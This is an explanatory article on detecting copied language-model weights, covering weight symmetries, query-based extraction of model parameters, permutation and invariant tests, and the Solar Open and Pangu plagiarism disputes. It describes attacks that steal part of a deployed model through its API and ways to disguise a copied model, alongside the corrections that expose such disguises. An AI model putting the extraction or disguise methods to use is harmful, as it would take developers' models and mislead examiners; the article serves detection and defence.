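| | First unit | Second unit | Output for a = 3, b = 1 | Output for a = 1, b = 3 |
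|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | (1, −1) | (2, 2) | 2 + 8 = 10 | 0 + 8 = 8 |
| Changed weights | (−1, 1) | (3, 1) | 0 + 10 = 10 | 2 + 6 = 8 |

The two versions agree for all non-negative a and b because ReLU(z) = z + ReLU(−z). Reversing the first unit's incoming weights removes a − b from the total, and the second unit, which is always active, adds it back. A test that allows only for reordering and positive scaling would not recognise the two versions as equivalent. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar describe this mechanism in general in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026). For a class of networks with two hidden layers, they list all the symmetries of typical weight settings and give an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function. They also construct networks in which every pair of consecutive layers is identifiable but the whole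 network is not, so checking layer by layer can miss a symmetry.

Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are by generating 5,000 random networks of each size and counting the independent ways in which small weight changes altered the output. Among four-layer networks, 25% of those with width 5 and 66% of those with width 15 reached the maximum count, which suggests that they had no hidden symmetries. With six layers, the figures were 1% and 5%. These networks were tiny and untrained, and the method can undercount, so the percentages are weak evidence about large trained models. They do show that identifiability can be rare even in architectures where the theorems guarantee that some networks have it.

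### Results for attention

Tran and colleagues state a uniqueness theorem for a single attention layer without rotary encoding. It applies when every head's matrices have full rank and no two heads have the same query–key product. If two layers meet these conditions and compute the same function, they must have the same number of heads, and they can differ only in the order of the heads and the invertible changes described in the previous section. *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) proves a similar result for grouped-query attention.

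Stacks of attention layers are harder. In January 2026, *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* listed the identifiability of deep non-linear attention as an open problem. In October, Konda (2026) solved it in *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* for a simplified model with one head per layer and no feed-forward layers or residual stream. In this model, the function typically determines the product of all the value matrices and each layer's query–key product expressed in the coordinates of the original input, but not the stored matrices themselves.

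A transformer's behaviour doesn't always determine its weights. If a layer's query–key product is zero, every token attends equally to all tokens, so they all leave the layer with the same vector. The queries and keys in later layers then have no effect on the output and could be anything.

Konda also shows that even when a model's function determines a weight exactly, the weight's effect on the output can be too small to measure. The proof uses input tokens whose vectors differ by a small amount ε. The first layer's scores change the average output by an amount proportional to ε², the second layer's by ε⁶ and the third's by ε¹⁸. If ε = 0.1, and ignoring constant factors, the third layer contributes about 10⁻¹⁸, while ordinary 64-bit arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. A real transformer's residual stream carries the differences between tokens past each layer, so these rates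 don't apply to it directly.

### Recovering weights from queries

If a function determines the weights, someone who can query it may be able to work them out. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (Rolnick and Körding, 2019) shows how to do this by locating the creases in a network's output. Rolnick and Körding proved that the method recovers a whole network, up to reordering and scaling, if the creases of every two connected units cross and a technical condition holds. In experiments, they recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers, and the second layer of two-layer networks.

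Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered weights much more precisely in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020). They treated the weights like the secret key of a cipher, and used about 3 million queries to recover a digit-recognition network with one hidden layer and 100,480 weights and biases in under an hour. The largest error in any recovered weight was about 1.4 billionths. They needed to know the architecture, submit arbitrary numbers as inputs, and see outputs computed in 64-bit arithmetic.

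A language model behind a commercial interface offers none of this, but its last layer is more exposed. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited the small size of the vector that enters the unembedding. This vector has 2,048 entries in the open model Pythia-1.4B, so all the model's lists of scores lie in a 2,048-dimensional space, however many tokens the vocabulary has. With enough lists, an attacker can find that space, and with it the unembedding matrix up to an unknown invertible matrix. The researchers recovered this layer from two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20, and found that their streams had 1,024 and 2,048 coordinates respectively. They estimated that doing the same for GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost under $2,000 in queries. They also proved that nobody can recover the layer exactly from outputs, because of the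 freedom to rotate the stream. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces in response to the work.

According to the same researchers, methods for small ReLU networks do not extend to the rest of a language model because its inputs are tokens, which nobody can vary by tiny amounts, and because it has attention, normalisation, smooth activation functions, rounded outputs and far more weights. Two papers make partial progress on these obstacles. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* (2026) addresses the gated feed-forward layers of current transformers, but its method queries one layer directly, outside any model. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) studies attention in what its authors call a "somewhat simplified setting" without immediate implications. An examiner currently cannot rebuild a large suspect model's weights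 from its replies and compare them with the source's.

### Where the theorems stop

Most of the ReLU results compare networks of the same architecture. Changing the architecture allows further exact disguises, some of them trivial. A hidden unit with output weight 2 can become two identical units with output weights 0.5 and 1.5. Applying ReLU twice gives the same result as applying it once, so someone can insert an extra ReLU layer that passes every value through unchanged. Removing layers is harder. Grillo and Montúfar show that most architectures have a region of weight settings in which all but exceptional settings give functions that no shallower network can reproduce. An examiner with the weights can see extra units and layers, but a program that expects two matrices of the same shape may fail to detect the copy.

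The theorems also assume that two functions agree exactly on a continuous range of inputs. A language model's inputs are discrete, so even two models that agreed exactly on every possible text would not meet this condition.

Approximate agreement is a bigger problem because it can leave the weights almost unconstrained. Two models can give nearly the same answers even though no symmetry brings their weights close together. For example, the function 1000 × ReLU(x) − 1000 × ReLU(x − 0.000001) stays between 0 and 0.001, so it is very close to a network whose weights are all zero. Yet rescaling cannot make all its weights small, because each unit's incoming weight times its output weight is always 1,000 in size.

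### What program obfuscation implies

Cryptographers have studied a more general kind of disguise, called obfuscation, which rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can understand how. Ideally, having the rewritten program would reveal nothing that queries could not. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2001), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, proved that no method achieves this for all programs. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov point out that their query setting also covers obfuscated models released publicly, so even where ideal obfuscation is possible, it would not protect the weights of a network they can extract through queries.

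A weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, is achievable in theory. It rewrites programs so that if two of them have equal size and compute the same function, no efficient test can distinguish the rewritten versions. Jain, Lin and Sahai (2021) showed how to build it from well-studied assumptions. Barak and colleagues had already pointed out that if a marked program and an unmarked one compute exactly the same function, obfuscation makes them indistinguishable, so no detector can reliably find the mark. Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues (2016), in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, showed that a mark can survive in some cryptographic programs if the marked program gives a different answer on a tiny share of inputs.

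In principle, someone can erase every trace that lies only in how a model is written, but this is a poor way to disguise a copied model. The 2021 construction has far too much overhead to be practical even for small programs, let alone a model with billions of weights. Its output would be a huge encrypted computation, which nobody could pass off as an ordinary transformer. The obfuscated program would also still compute the source model's function. Independently trained models do not agree exactly on every input, so that agreement would be strong evidence of copying.

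### What each kind of disguise costs

Exact rearrangement takes very little computation and no data. Rotating the 4,096-coordinate stream of Llama 2-7B takes about as much arithmetic as running the model on 4,096 tokens, or some 3,000 words of text. Training used 2 trillion tokens, each needing about three times as much arithmetic as a token does when the model is run, so the rotation takes less than a billionth of the arithmetic that training did.

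Replacing part of a model takes more work. Someone can give a layer new random weights and train it to imitate the old one, as Zhu and colleagues did to test their detection method. The training requires data and computing time, the new layer doesn't match the old one exactly, and the other layers still have the source's weights.

A student network distilled from a teacher can end up with none of the teacher's weights, but this requires a full training run, or enough of one to reach the desired quality. The uniqueness theorems allow the weights to differ because the student only approximates its teacher. If a tanh student matched its teacher on every input, and both met Fefferman and Markel's conditions, it would have the teacher's weights up to the order and sign of the neurons, whatever random weights it started from.

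## Comparing weights as they stand

An examiner with both models' files can start by assuming that nobody has disguised the weights. If that is true, any copied weights are still in the same positions as in the source, and a direct comparison can give overwhelming evidence of copying. But the result can be badly misleading if the examiner compares only a summary of the weights or doesn't know how unrelated models would score. Public accusations against Huawei in 2025 and the South Korean company Upstage in 2026 relied on scores of this kind.

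### Files, configurations and tokenizers

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a code of 64 characters. Changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated code, so if the two weight files have the same hash, they are identical. Different hashes don't rule out copying, because saving the same weights at a different precision, or splitting them across four files instead of three, changes every hash. Hashing each matrix separately avoids the splitting problem and can reveal a partial copy, but a single step of fine-tuning can change every matrix and therefore every hash.

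The configuration file describes the architecture: the number of blocks, the width of the residual stream, the number of heads and hidden units, the size of the vocabulary and some minor settings. These numbers fix the shape of every matrix. A matching architecture is weak evidence of copying, because developers adopt published designs so that existing software can run their models. Zhu and colleagues collected 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture, which came from six base models that different companies and non-profits had trained from scratch. Of the 210 pairs these models form, 141 are independent, so an examiner who took a shared architecture as proof of copying would have been wrong about two-thirds of the pairs.

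Yi-34B, from the Chinese company 01.AI, drew criticism for borrowing the architecture of Meta's Llama (zhangxinyue, 2025, *Huawei Denies Plagiarism in Pangu AI Model*). A model can use another's architecture without using its weights. Pruning or enlarging a copied model changes the shapes of its weights, so a difference in shape doesn't rule out copying.

A tokenizer consists of a vocabulary of tokens and the rules for splitting text into them. Two models with the same tokenizer may have taken it from the same public source, so the examiner learns more from the details of a partial match. Upstage compared its own tokenizer with that of GLM-4.5-Air, the Chinese model that a critic had accused it of copying. According to Digital Today, Upstage counted about 80,000 shared tokens and reported a 41% overlap, compared with more than 70% for tokenizers of the same family. The percentage depends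 on the denominator. The shared tokens are 41% of Upstage's 196,000, but 53% of GLM-4.5-Air's roughly 150,000 and 30% of all the distinct tokens in either vocabulary.

A low overlap suggests that the developer built a separate tokenizer, but it is weak evidence about the rest of the model. Someone can replace a tokenizer and train new embedding rows for the new tokens while keeping the source's attention and feed-forward weights.

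### Why a raw distance needs a baseline

If the shapes match, the examiner can compare each weight in the suspect with the weight at the same position in the source. Suppose fine-tuning changes a matrix by 5% of its norm, in a direction unrelated to the original weights. The cosine similarity between the old and new matrices is then 1/√(1 + 0.05²), or about 0.999, and the Euclidean distance is 5% of the original norm. For two unrelated matrices with equal norms and weights that average about zero, the cosine similarity is near 0 and the distance is about 141% of their norm.

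These cases are easy to tell apart, but not by distance alone. If heavy fine-tuning moves a source matrix of size 100 by 20, the derived pair is 20 apart, while two unrelated matrices of size 10 are only about 14 apart. An examiner who flagged every distance below 15 would flag the unrelated pair and clear the derived one. This happens with real models. Zhu and colleagues note that Xu et al. (2024) had rejected Euclidean distance as an indicator because some derived pairs were further apart than some independent ones.

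The examiner needs to know how far apart these two models would be if they were unrelated. Shuffling one model's hidden units provides that distance. In the example, shuffling would put the derived pair about 140 apart, so the real distance of 20 is extremely small by comparison. The unrelated pair would still be about 14 apart after shuffling, so its real distance is not unusual. Zhu and colleagues suggest that their test succeeds where the raw distance failed because the shuffles in effect standardise that distance.

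### The shuffle test step by step

The test has four steps:

1. Compute a similarity score between the two models, such as the Euclidean distance with a minus sign in front, summed over layers.
2. Shuffle the hidden units of one model at random, moving each unit's incoming and outgoing weights together so that the model's function stays the same.
3. Compute the score again, and repeat the shuffle and the score T times.
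4. Count the shuffles that score at least as high as the real order. If there are k of them, the p-value is (k + 1)/(T + 1).

If a shuffle ties with the real order, a random draw decides which ranks higher. For language models, Zhu and colleagues also shuffle the coordinates of the residual stream, applying the same order to every matrix that reads from the stream or writes to it.

The three-unit network from earlier is small enough to try every order. Its units have incoming weights (1, 2), (3, −1) and (−2, 1) and output weights 1, 2 and −1. Suppose a little further training changes the incoming weights to (1.1, 2), (3, −0.8) and (−2, 1), and the output weights to 1, 2 and −1.1. The distances from this suspect to the source, with the source's units in each possible order, are:

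| Order of the source's units | Distance to the suspect |
|---|---|
| First, second, third (the real order) | 0.24 |
| Second, first, third | 5.14 |
| Third, second, first | 5.39 |
| Second, third, first | 8.08 |
| Third, first, second | 8.13 |
| First, third, second | 8.71 |

The real order is by far the closest. The source's training could just as easily have produced the same units in any of the six orders, so if the suspect were independent, the real order would have had a one-in-six chance of coming closest. The p-value is therefore 1/6, or about 0.17. It cannot be lower in a network this small, however closely the weights agree.

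A full-sized model has far too many possible orders to try them all, so the examiner tests a random sample. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/100, which occurs when no shuffle beats the real order. If 37 shuffles beat it, the p-value is 0.38.

These p-values are exact, so two independent models have exactly a 1% chance of producing a p-value of 0.01, a 5% chance of producing one of 0.05 or less, and so on. The examiner doesn't have to assume that the weights follow a bell curve or know what text either model was trained on.

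### What the test assumes

The argument depends on two assumptions about the model whose hidden units the examiner shuffles. First, its starting weights were drawn at random in a way that made every order of the units equally likely. Second, shuffling the units before training would give the same result as shuffling them after training.

Zhu and colleagues explain that standard ways of setting a network's initial weights satisfy the first assumption. Common training algorithms such as stochastic gradient descent and Adam satisfy the second, because they apply the same rule to every unit. A training run that set each unit's learning rate according to its number would violate the second assumption. So would dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training, if the choice of units counts as a fixed part of the training procedure, because the procedure then does not treat all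 units alike. The researchers extend their proof to cover dropout as a random process, and add that developers of language models rarely use dropout any more.

Neither assumption concerns the other model, so a developer who knows how its own model was made can shuffle that model and test any suspect against it without trusting the suspect's maker. Whatever the maker did, an independent suspect has at most a 1% chance of getting a p-value of 0.01 or lower.

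### Getting far below 0.01

Someone who searches through many models needs a p-value below 0.01, since one unrelated model in a hundred will reach 0.01 by chance. More shuffles allow smaller p-values, but a p-value of one in a million needs at least 999,999 shuffles, and each requires another comparison of all the weights.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a score whose distribution for independent models is known in advance. The score uses the up matrix U of a feed-forward layer, in which each row belongs to one hidden unit. They compute the cosine similarity between every row of one model's matrix and every row of the other's. For Llama 2-7B, whose up matrix has 11,008 rows, this means about 121 million cosines per layer. An assignment algorithm then pairs the rows one to one to maximize their total similarity.

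In a fine-tuned copy, unit 1 should pair with unit 1, unit 2 with unit 2, and so on. Between independent models, the best pairing should look like a random order. Spearman correlation measures how close the pairing comes to the original order:

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)),

where h is the number of units and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's. It is 1 when every unit pairs with its counterpart and averages 0 for random pairings.

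If the third unit in a five-unit layer pairs with the fourth, the fourth with the third, and the others with their counterparts, the squared differences add up to 2, so r = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Five of the 120 possible pairings have a correlation of at least 0.9, namely the perfect one and the four that swap two neighbours. The p-value is therefore 5/120, or about 0.04.

With thousands of units, there are too many pairings to count, but a standard formula converts the correlation into a p-value using Student's t-distribution. The large number of units makes the test very sensitive. With 11,008 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives a p-value below 10⁻²⁵, even though the pairing would look almost random. A second version of the test pairs hidden units by their values on random sequences of tokens instead of by their rows in U.

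Each layer gives a p-value, and Fisher's method combines them. It adds up the natural logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the total by −2 and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution that has two degrees of freedom for each layer. If all 32 layers of a model had a p-value of 0.1, none would be remarkable alone, but the combined statistic would be 147, and chance would produce a value that high less than twice in a hundred million tries. Fisher's method requires the p-values to be independent, and Zhu and colleagues prove that they are, because the units in one layer can change order without affecting the order in any other.

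### The Llama models and Miqu-70B

Of the 210 pairs of Llama-7B models, 69 are not independent. These pairs consist of a base model and its fine-tune, two fine-tunes of the same base, or a fine-tune and a model fine-tuned from it, such as Code Llama and the mathematics model Llemma. For all 69 pairs, both versions of the matching test gave p-values below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value that the researchers' 64-bit arithmetic could represent at full precision. The distance-based test gave 0.01, the lowest p-value possible with 99 shuffles.

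The p-values for the 141 independent pairs spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should. A threshold of 0.01 should therefore wrongly flag one or two of those pairs by chance. With the matching test, an examiner could lower the threshold to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and still detect every derived pair in this collection.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much the models' predictions differed. Code Llama's predictions were further from those of Llama 2, its base model, than the predictions of two independent models were. All the tests that used the weights correctly identified Code Llama as derived from Llama 2.

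The same matching test linked Miqu-70B to Llama 2-70B. Zhu and colleagues cite Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as confirming that Miqu had leaked. They compared Llama 2-70B with three models that share its architecture, and only Miqu had a tiny p-value. The other two, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values above 0.5, so the shared architecture cannot explain Miqu's result. The test establishes that the weights of Miqu and Llama 2 have a common origin, but not that Mistral did anything improper, since Meta had published Llama 2 for others to build on.

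### How a rearranged copy escapes

All of these tests depend on the suspect's units being in their original order. Suppose the suspect is an exact copy of the three-unit network, but with its units in the order third, first, second. When the examiner compares it with each of the six possible orders of the source's units, the distances are 0, 5.3, 5.3, 8.1, 8.1 and 8.7. The order in the source's file gives one of the two distances of 8.1, so it ranks fourth or fifth, depending on how the tie is broken. The p-value is therefore 4/6 or 5/6, even though every weight was copied exactly.

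The matching version fails for the same reason. Suppose someone reorders a five-unit layer so that the source's units 1 to 5 move to positions 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2. The algorithm pairs every unit with its true counterpart, at a cosine of 1. But the squared differences in position add up to 26, so r = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3, which looks like the result for an unrelated model. The cosines are strong evidence of copying, but the final step ignores them and measures only whether the pairs are in file order.

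A very low p-value is therefore strong evidence of shared origin, while a high one can mean either that the models are independent or that someone has rearranged the copy. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this about their test and designed a second one for rearranged models. Direct cosine similarity between weights has the same weakness. *SELF* leaves it out of its main benchmark because simple transformations defeat it, which the paper says limits its practical use.

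### A cosine of 0.99 between unrelated vectors

Rearranging the weights makes a real copy look unrelated, and an unsuitable summary of the weights can make unrelated models look like copies. The standard example is the list of normalisation gains. Developers usually start every gain at 1, and many stay fairly close to a common positive value during training. Two such lists, treated as vectors, therefore point in roughly the same direction even if the models are unrelated.

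If two independent lists of n gains each have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, their expected dot product is n × 1 × 1 = n, because the variations around the mean cancel out on average. The expected squared length of each list is n × (1² + 0.1²) = 1.01n. The cosine similarity is therefore close to n/(1.01n), or 0.990.

This number comes from the mean of the gains, as an example with four gains shows. The lists (1.1, 0.9, 1.1, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.1, 0.9, 0.9) have a dot product of 4.00 and squared lengths of 4.04, so their cosine is 0.990. Subtracting the mean of 1 leaves (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, −0.1, −0.1), whose dot product is exactly 0, so no similarity remains.

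The cosine of two lists, after subtracting each list's mean from its entries, is their Pearson correlation. For unrelated lists it is close to 0, typically within about 0.03 for lists of 4,096 gains. An examiner comparing gains should use this correlation, and should also compute it for pairs of models whose history is known.

### Solar Open 100B and GLM-4.5-Air

Upstage unveiled Solar Open 100B on 30 December 2025 as its entry in a South Korean government programme to develop domestic AI models. The programme required entrants to train from scratch. KoreaTechDesk reports that the science ministry looked for random starting weights and a complete training record, and that reusing pre-trained weights would disqualify a model.

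On 1 January 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the Korean start-up Sionic AI, publicly alleged that Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His evidence was that the two models' normalisation gains had a cosine similarity of 96.8% in certain layers, according to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*. Two independent sets of gains would have the same similarity if the standard deviation of each were about 18% of its mean.

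Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, replied the next day at a public session streamed online. Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* reports that he called the similarity a statistical illusion and compared it to finding that two English dictionaries have similar contents. Upstage had redone the comparison using Pearson correlation and found that the patterns in the two models did not match. It also disclosed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

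The logs are direct evidence about whether Upstage trained from scratch. KoreaTechDesk describes curves in which the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, began high and gradually fell. A randomly initialised model with a vocabulary of 196,000 tokens gives each token roughly equal probability, so its loss starts near ln(196,000), or about 12.2. If training had begun with another company's finished weights, the loss would normally start much lower, unless a new tokenizer had disrupted the model. A developer could fake a loss curve, but outsiders can run saved checkpoints to see whether their performance matches the logs.

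One of Kim's arguments was weaker. He said that the gains made up only 0.0004% of the model and, according to Digital Today, that the other 99.9996% was completely different from other models. The first figure, about 400,000 weights out of 100 billion, is the share of the model that Ko had compared, and is not evidence about the rest. Even so, 400,000 numbers would have been more than enough to raise a serious suspicion if the two sets of gains had agreed closely after their means were subtracted.

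Ko deleted his original report. In a follow-up post, he said the two models' token embeddings had virtually the same distribution, but attributed this to nearly identical architectures and training code. He now alleged that Upstage had used most of GLM's training code without crediting it. Upstage denied that too, arguing that Zhipu had never published its training code, so nobody could reuse it. Upstage acknowledged using parts of an open-source Hugging Face codebase in the software that runs the model, and said it had updated the licence wording to credit the source accurately.

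On 3 January, Ko apologised for making the allegation before carrying out further internal checks and cross-verification. His company, Sionic AI, also published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which puts the original cosine at 0.99 and explains that the shared mean of the gains can inflate it. With the means removed, the figure fell to about 0.01. Phi, an unrelated model, scored about 0.02 against GLM, while INTELLECT, which derives from GLM, scored about 1.0. These comparisons provide the baseline missing from the first report. They also show that gains, when measured properly, can clearly indicate that one model derives from another. Sionic AI concluded that the gains alone were insufficient to support its original claim.

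Zero correlation in the gains does not quite prove that Solar Open is independent, since someone can move gains into neighbouring matrices and replace them with any others. But nobody presented evidence that Upstage had done this, and the original accusation was based on the gains.

### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5-14B

During the Solar dispute, Lim Sung-bin, a statistician at Korea University, told KoreaTechDesk that cosine similarity alone could not establish plagiarism and called for checks based on variance and distributions. Those checks can also mislead, and the accusation against Huawei six months earlier had been based on them.

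On 30 June 2025, Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a mixture-of-experts model with 72 billion weights. A model of this type has many alternative feed-forward layers and uses only a few of them for each token. On 4 July, a group called HonestAGI posted a paper on GitHub alleging that Huawei had built Pangu Pro MoE by upcycling Qwen2.5-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba. Upcycling would duplicate or divide the smaller model's feed-forward layers but could keep its attention matrices.

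In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) calculate the standard deviation of all the weights in each attention matrix, which gives one number per layer for each of Q, K, V and O. They then compute the Pearson correlation between the two models' sequences of numbers, stretching the shorter sequence if one model has fewer layers. For Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B, the correlations were 0.867 for Q, 0.928 for K, 0.939 for V and 0.973 for O, an average of 0.927. In a comparison of twelve models, most pairs scored between 0.3 and 0.7.

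The paper also examines models whose origins are documented. Nvidia's fine-tune of Llama 3.1-70B had almost the same curves as its base, and Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, which Alibaba made by upcycling a smaller Qwen model, still strongly resembled that model. The feed-forward weights of Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also showed similar patterns. The two models use different tokenizers, and to explain this, Yoon and colleagues guess that Huawei gave the mismatched tokens new random embeddings.

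Pearson correlation removes the shared mean, so this method avoids the mistake in the first Solar analysis. However, it discards a lot of information, reducing the about 1.26 billion query weights in Qwen2.5-14B to 48 standard deviations, one per layer. Rearranging the weights in a matrix doesn't change their standard deviation, which helps to detect copies disguised that way. But two matrices with no weights in common can also have the same standard deviation.

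The remaining curve shows how the spread of the weights changes with depth, and independent models can have similar curves. For example, the sequences (1, 2, 3, 4) and (1, 3, 4, 4) have a correlation of 0.91 because both rise. Yoon and colleagues report using p-values for their correlations, but the usual formula treats each layer as an independent observation. Their method of stretching sequences assumes that the values change smoothly from layer to layer. If they do, neighbouring layers are not independent and the p-values will be too small. Shuffling hidden units cannot provide a better baseline, because it leaves the standard deviations unchanged.

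The known derivations show that descendants often have high scores. To use a high score as evidence of descent, an examiner also has to know how often independent models score that high, and twelve models are too few to establish that. Correlations within the Qwen family ranged from 0.4 to 0.9.

In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) tested the same statistic on a larger collection. They compared pairs of models from unrelated developers with pairs from the same series but of different sizes, such as Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two groups' scores overlapped so much that no threshold separated them well. Scores for models fine-tuned from a shared base were high, as Yoon and colleagues had found.

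Chen and colleagues present the overlap as a failure to recognise models from the same series. For tracing inherited weights, it is more worrying that the statistic links these models at all. Models of different sizes usually start from separate random weights, so a test of inheritance should treat them as independent. Chen and colleagues' own score separates the series better, and it uses almost the same quantity, the size of each matrix, which is proportional to the standard deviation when the weights average zero. The pattern of spreads across layers therefore seems to reflect how a developer trains its models as well as where their weights came from. A score of 0.927 between models from two companies is still unusual enough to investigate, but it does not show that one contains the other's weights.

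Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied the allegation on 5 July. According to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025), the lab said the model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and pointed to innovations in the model's architecture and its training on Huawei's own Ascend chips. Critics on Chinese forums also questioned whether standard deviations could establish that two models were related, according to zhangxinyue.

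HonestAGI's post also cited a notice in Huawei's published code that read "Copyright 2024 The Qwen team, Alibaba Group". Zhang (2025) reports in *Huawei Refutes Plagiarism Accusations Against Pangu LLM* that the lab acknowledged basing some basic components on "portions of open-source code from other open-source LLMs", and said it had followed the licences and marked the copyright as they required. The notice is good evidence that Huawei used Qwen's code, which Huawei did not dispute, but a developer can reuse a model's code without its weights because they are separate files.

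HonestAGI's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, but The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims* notes that an archived copy survives. The removal was not a retraction like Ko's, and Huawei, unlike Upstage, did not disclose training records with its denial. Testing the allegation properly would require comparing the two models' individual attention weights, allowing for any reordering and for the 13 trillion tokens of training that Huawei reported.

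## Comparing weights that may have been rearranged

Reordering a copied model's hidden units or rotating its residual stream can defeat any test that compares weights position by position. An examiner can instead compute invariants, which are quantities that the rearrangement cannot change, or work out the rearrangement and undo it. A third option is to find parts of the network that every rearrangement must move together, and check whether the same rearrangement matches each of them to the source.

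### Products that cancel the rearrangement

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *HuRef*, built invariants by multiplying matrices from the same model. Write E for the embedding matrix, which has one row per token. Each block then gives three products:

EQᵀKEᵀ, EVᵀOᵀEᵀ and EGᵀDᵀEᵀ.

HuRef does not state which matrices the third product uses, but Zhu and colleagues inferred from its experiments that they are the gate and down matrices. Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the first table is the dot product of one token's query with another token's key, calculated directly from the embeddings, without normalisation or position encoding.

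A rotation R of the stream turns E into ERᵀ, Q into QRᵀ and K into KRᵀ. The first product becomes

ERᵀ · RQᵀ · KRᵀ · REᵀ = EQᵀKEᵀ,

because each RᵀR is the identity. Reordering the stream's coordinates is a special case, so it cancels too. So does any invertible change A to the queries and keys, since QᵀAᵀ(A⁻¹)ᵀK = QᵀK. In the third product, reordering the hidden units turns GᵀDᵀ into GᵀPᵀPDᵀ, which is GᵀDᵀ again.

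The examiner then takes the cosine similarity between the two models' tables. *HuRef* relies on the observation that the direction of a model's weights barely changes once pretraining has converged, so a fine-tune should score close to 1. Zhu and colleagues computed these scores against Llama 2-7B, both for ordinary models and for models whose streams they had rotated and whose normalisation gains they had replaced:

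| Model compared with Llama 2-7B | First product | Second product | Third product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna (fine-tune) | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.992 |
| Nous-Hermes (fine-tune) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| First-generation Llama (independent) | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| AmberChat (independent) | 0.129 | −0.009 | 0.020 |
| OpenLLaMA (independent) | 0.108 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Llama 2-7B, disguised | 0.077 | 0.091 | 0.101 |
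| Vicuna, disguised | 0.155 | 0.093 | 0.098 |
| Nous-Hermes, disguised | 0.033 | 0.072 | 0.106 |

A disguised copy of Llama 2-7B scored only about 0.08 to 0.10 against the original. On the first product, the scores of the disguised and independent models overlapped. On the other two, all three disguised models scored slightly higher than all three independent ones, but the gap is too small to set a threshold from only six models.

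### Putting the gains back

The products fail because of the new gains; the rotation alone would have cancelled. If the old gains are γ and the new ones γ′, the disguised model stores its query matrix as Q diag(γ)Rᵀ diag(1/γ′). When the examiner multiplies the stored matrices, diag(1/γ′) falls between Rᵀ and R and stops them from cancelling.

The remedy is to multiply each matrix that reads from the stream by the gains that the model applies just before it. For the source, this gives Q̄ = Q diag(γ). For the disguised copy, it gives

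Q diag(γ)Rᵀ diag(1/γ′) diag(γ′) = Q̄Rᵀ,

which is what a plain rotation does to a matrix. K̄ becomes K̄Rᵀ in the same way, so EQ̄ᵀK̄Eᵀ is the same for both models. V needs the attention gains too, and G needs the gains that precede the feed-forward layer. O and D write to the stream instead of reading from it, so they need no correction.

A stream with two coordinates can illustrate this. Suppose the gains are (2, 0.5), a query row is (3, 4), a key row is (1, 2) and a token's vector is (1, 1). The rows' dot products with the vector are 7 and 3, so the uncorrected entry for that token with itself is 7 × 3 = 21. With the gains included, the rows are (6, 2) and (2, 1), and the entry is 8 × 3 = 24. If the stream is then given a quarter turn and the gains are set to (1, 2), the token's vector becomes (−1, 1) and the stored rows become (−2, 3) and (−1, 1). The uncorrected entry is now 5 × 2 = 10.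 Multiplying the stored rows by the new gains gives (−2, 6) and (−1, 2), and the entry is again 8 × 3 = 24.

Zhu and colleagues' low scores are for the uncorrected products, so they aren't evidence against the corrected ones. The correction also matters for models that nobody meant to disguise. Engineers who rotate a model for compression usually merge its gains into the neighbouring matrices first, and this merging alone changes the uncorrected products unless the gains were all equal.

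Rounding can also disturb the products. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that the invariant-based score remained stable for most of the quantised models tested, but not for OLMo-2-7B.

HuRef also aimed to let developers publish a fingerprint without publishing the weights. According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef converts the invariants into an image that people can compare by eye, and uses zero-knowledge proofs to verify it. These proofs let others check that a calculation is correct without seeing its inputs. But if the invariants are uncorrected, a valid proof would confirm only that the calculation was carried out correctly, even though it computes the wrong quantity.

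### Fingerprints made from singular values

HuRef's products have the embedding at both ends, so an examiner can compare two models only on tokens they share. *Ghost in the Transformer*, by Wang, Ma and colleagues, avoids this restriction by leaving out the embedding and taking the singular values of products of attention matrices such as QᵀK. A rotation R turns QᵀK into RQᵀKRᵀ, which has the same singular values. The gains affect these products as they do HuRef's, and the same correction works.

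The fingerprint in *SELF* combines singular values with eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix stretches the directions that it does not turn. Reordering a whole model moved the fingerprint by only 0.0049. The gains moved along with their coordinates in that experiment, so the result does not cover a copy with new gains. Changes to the queries and keys that cancel in the attention scores moved the fingerprint by at most 0.0259.

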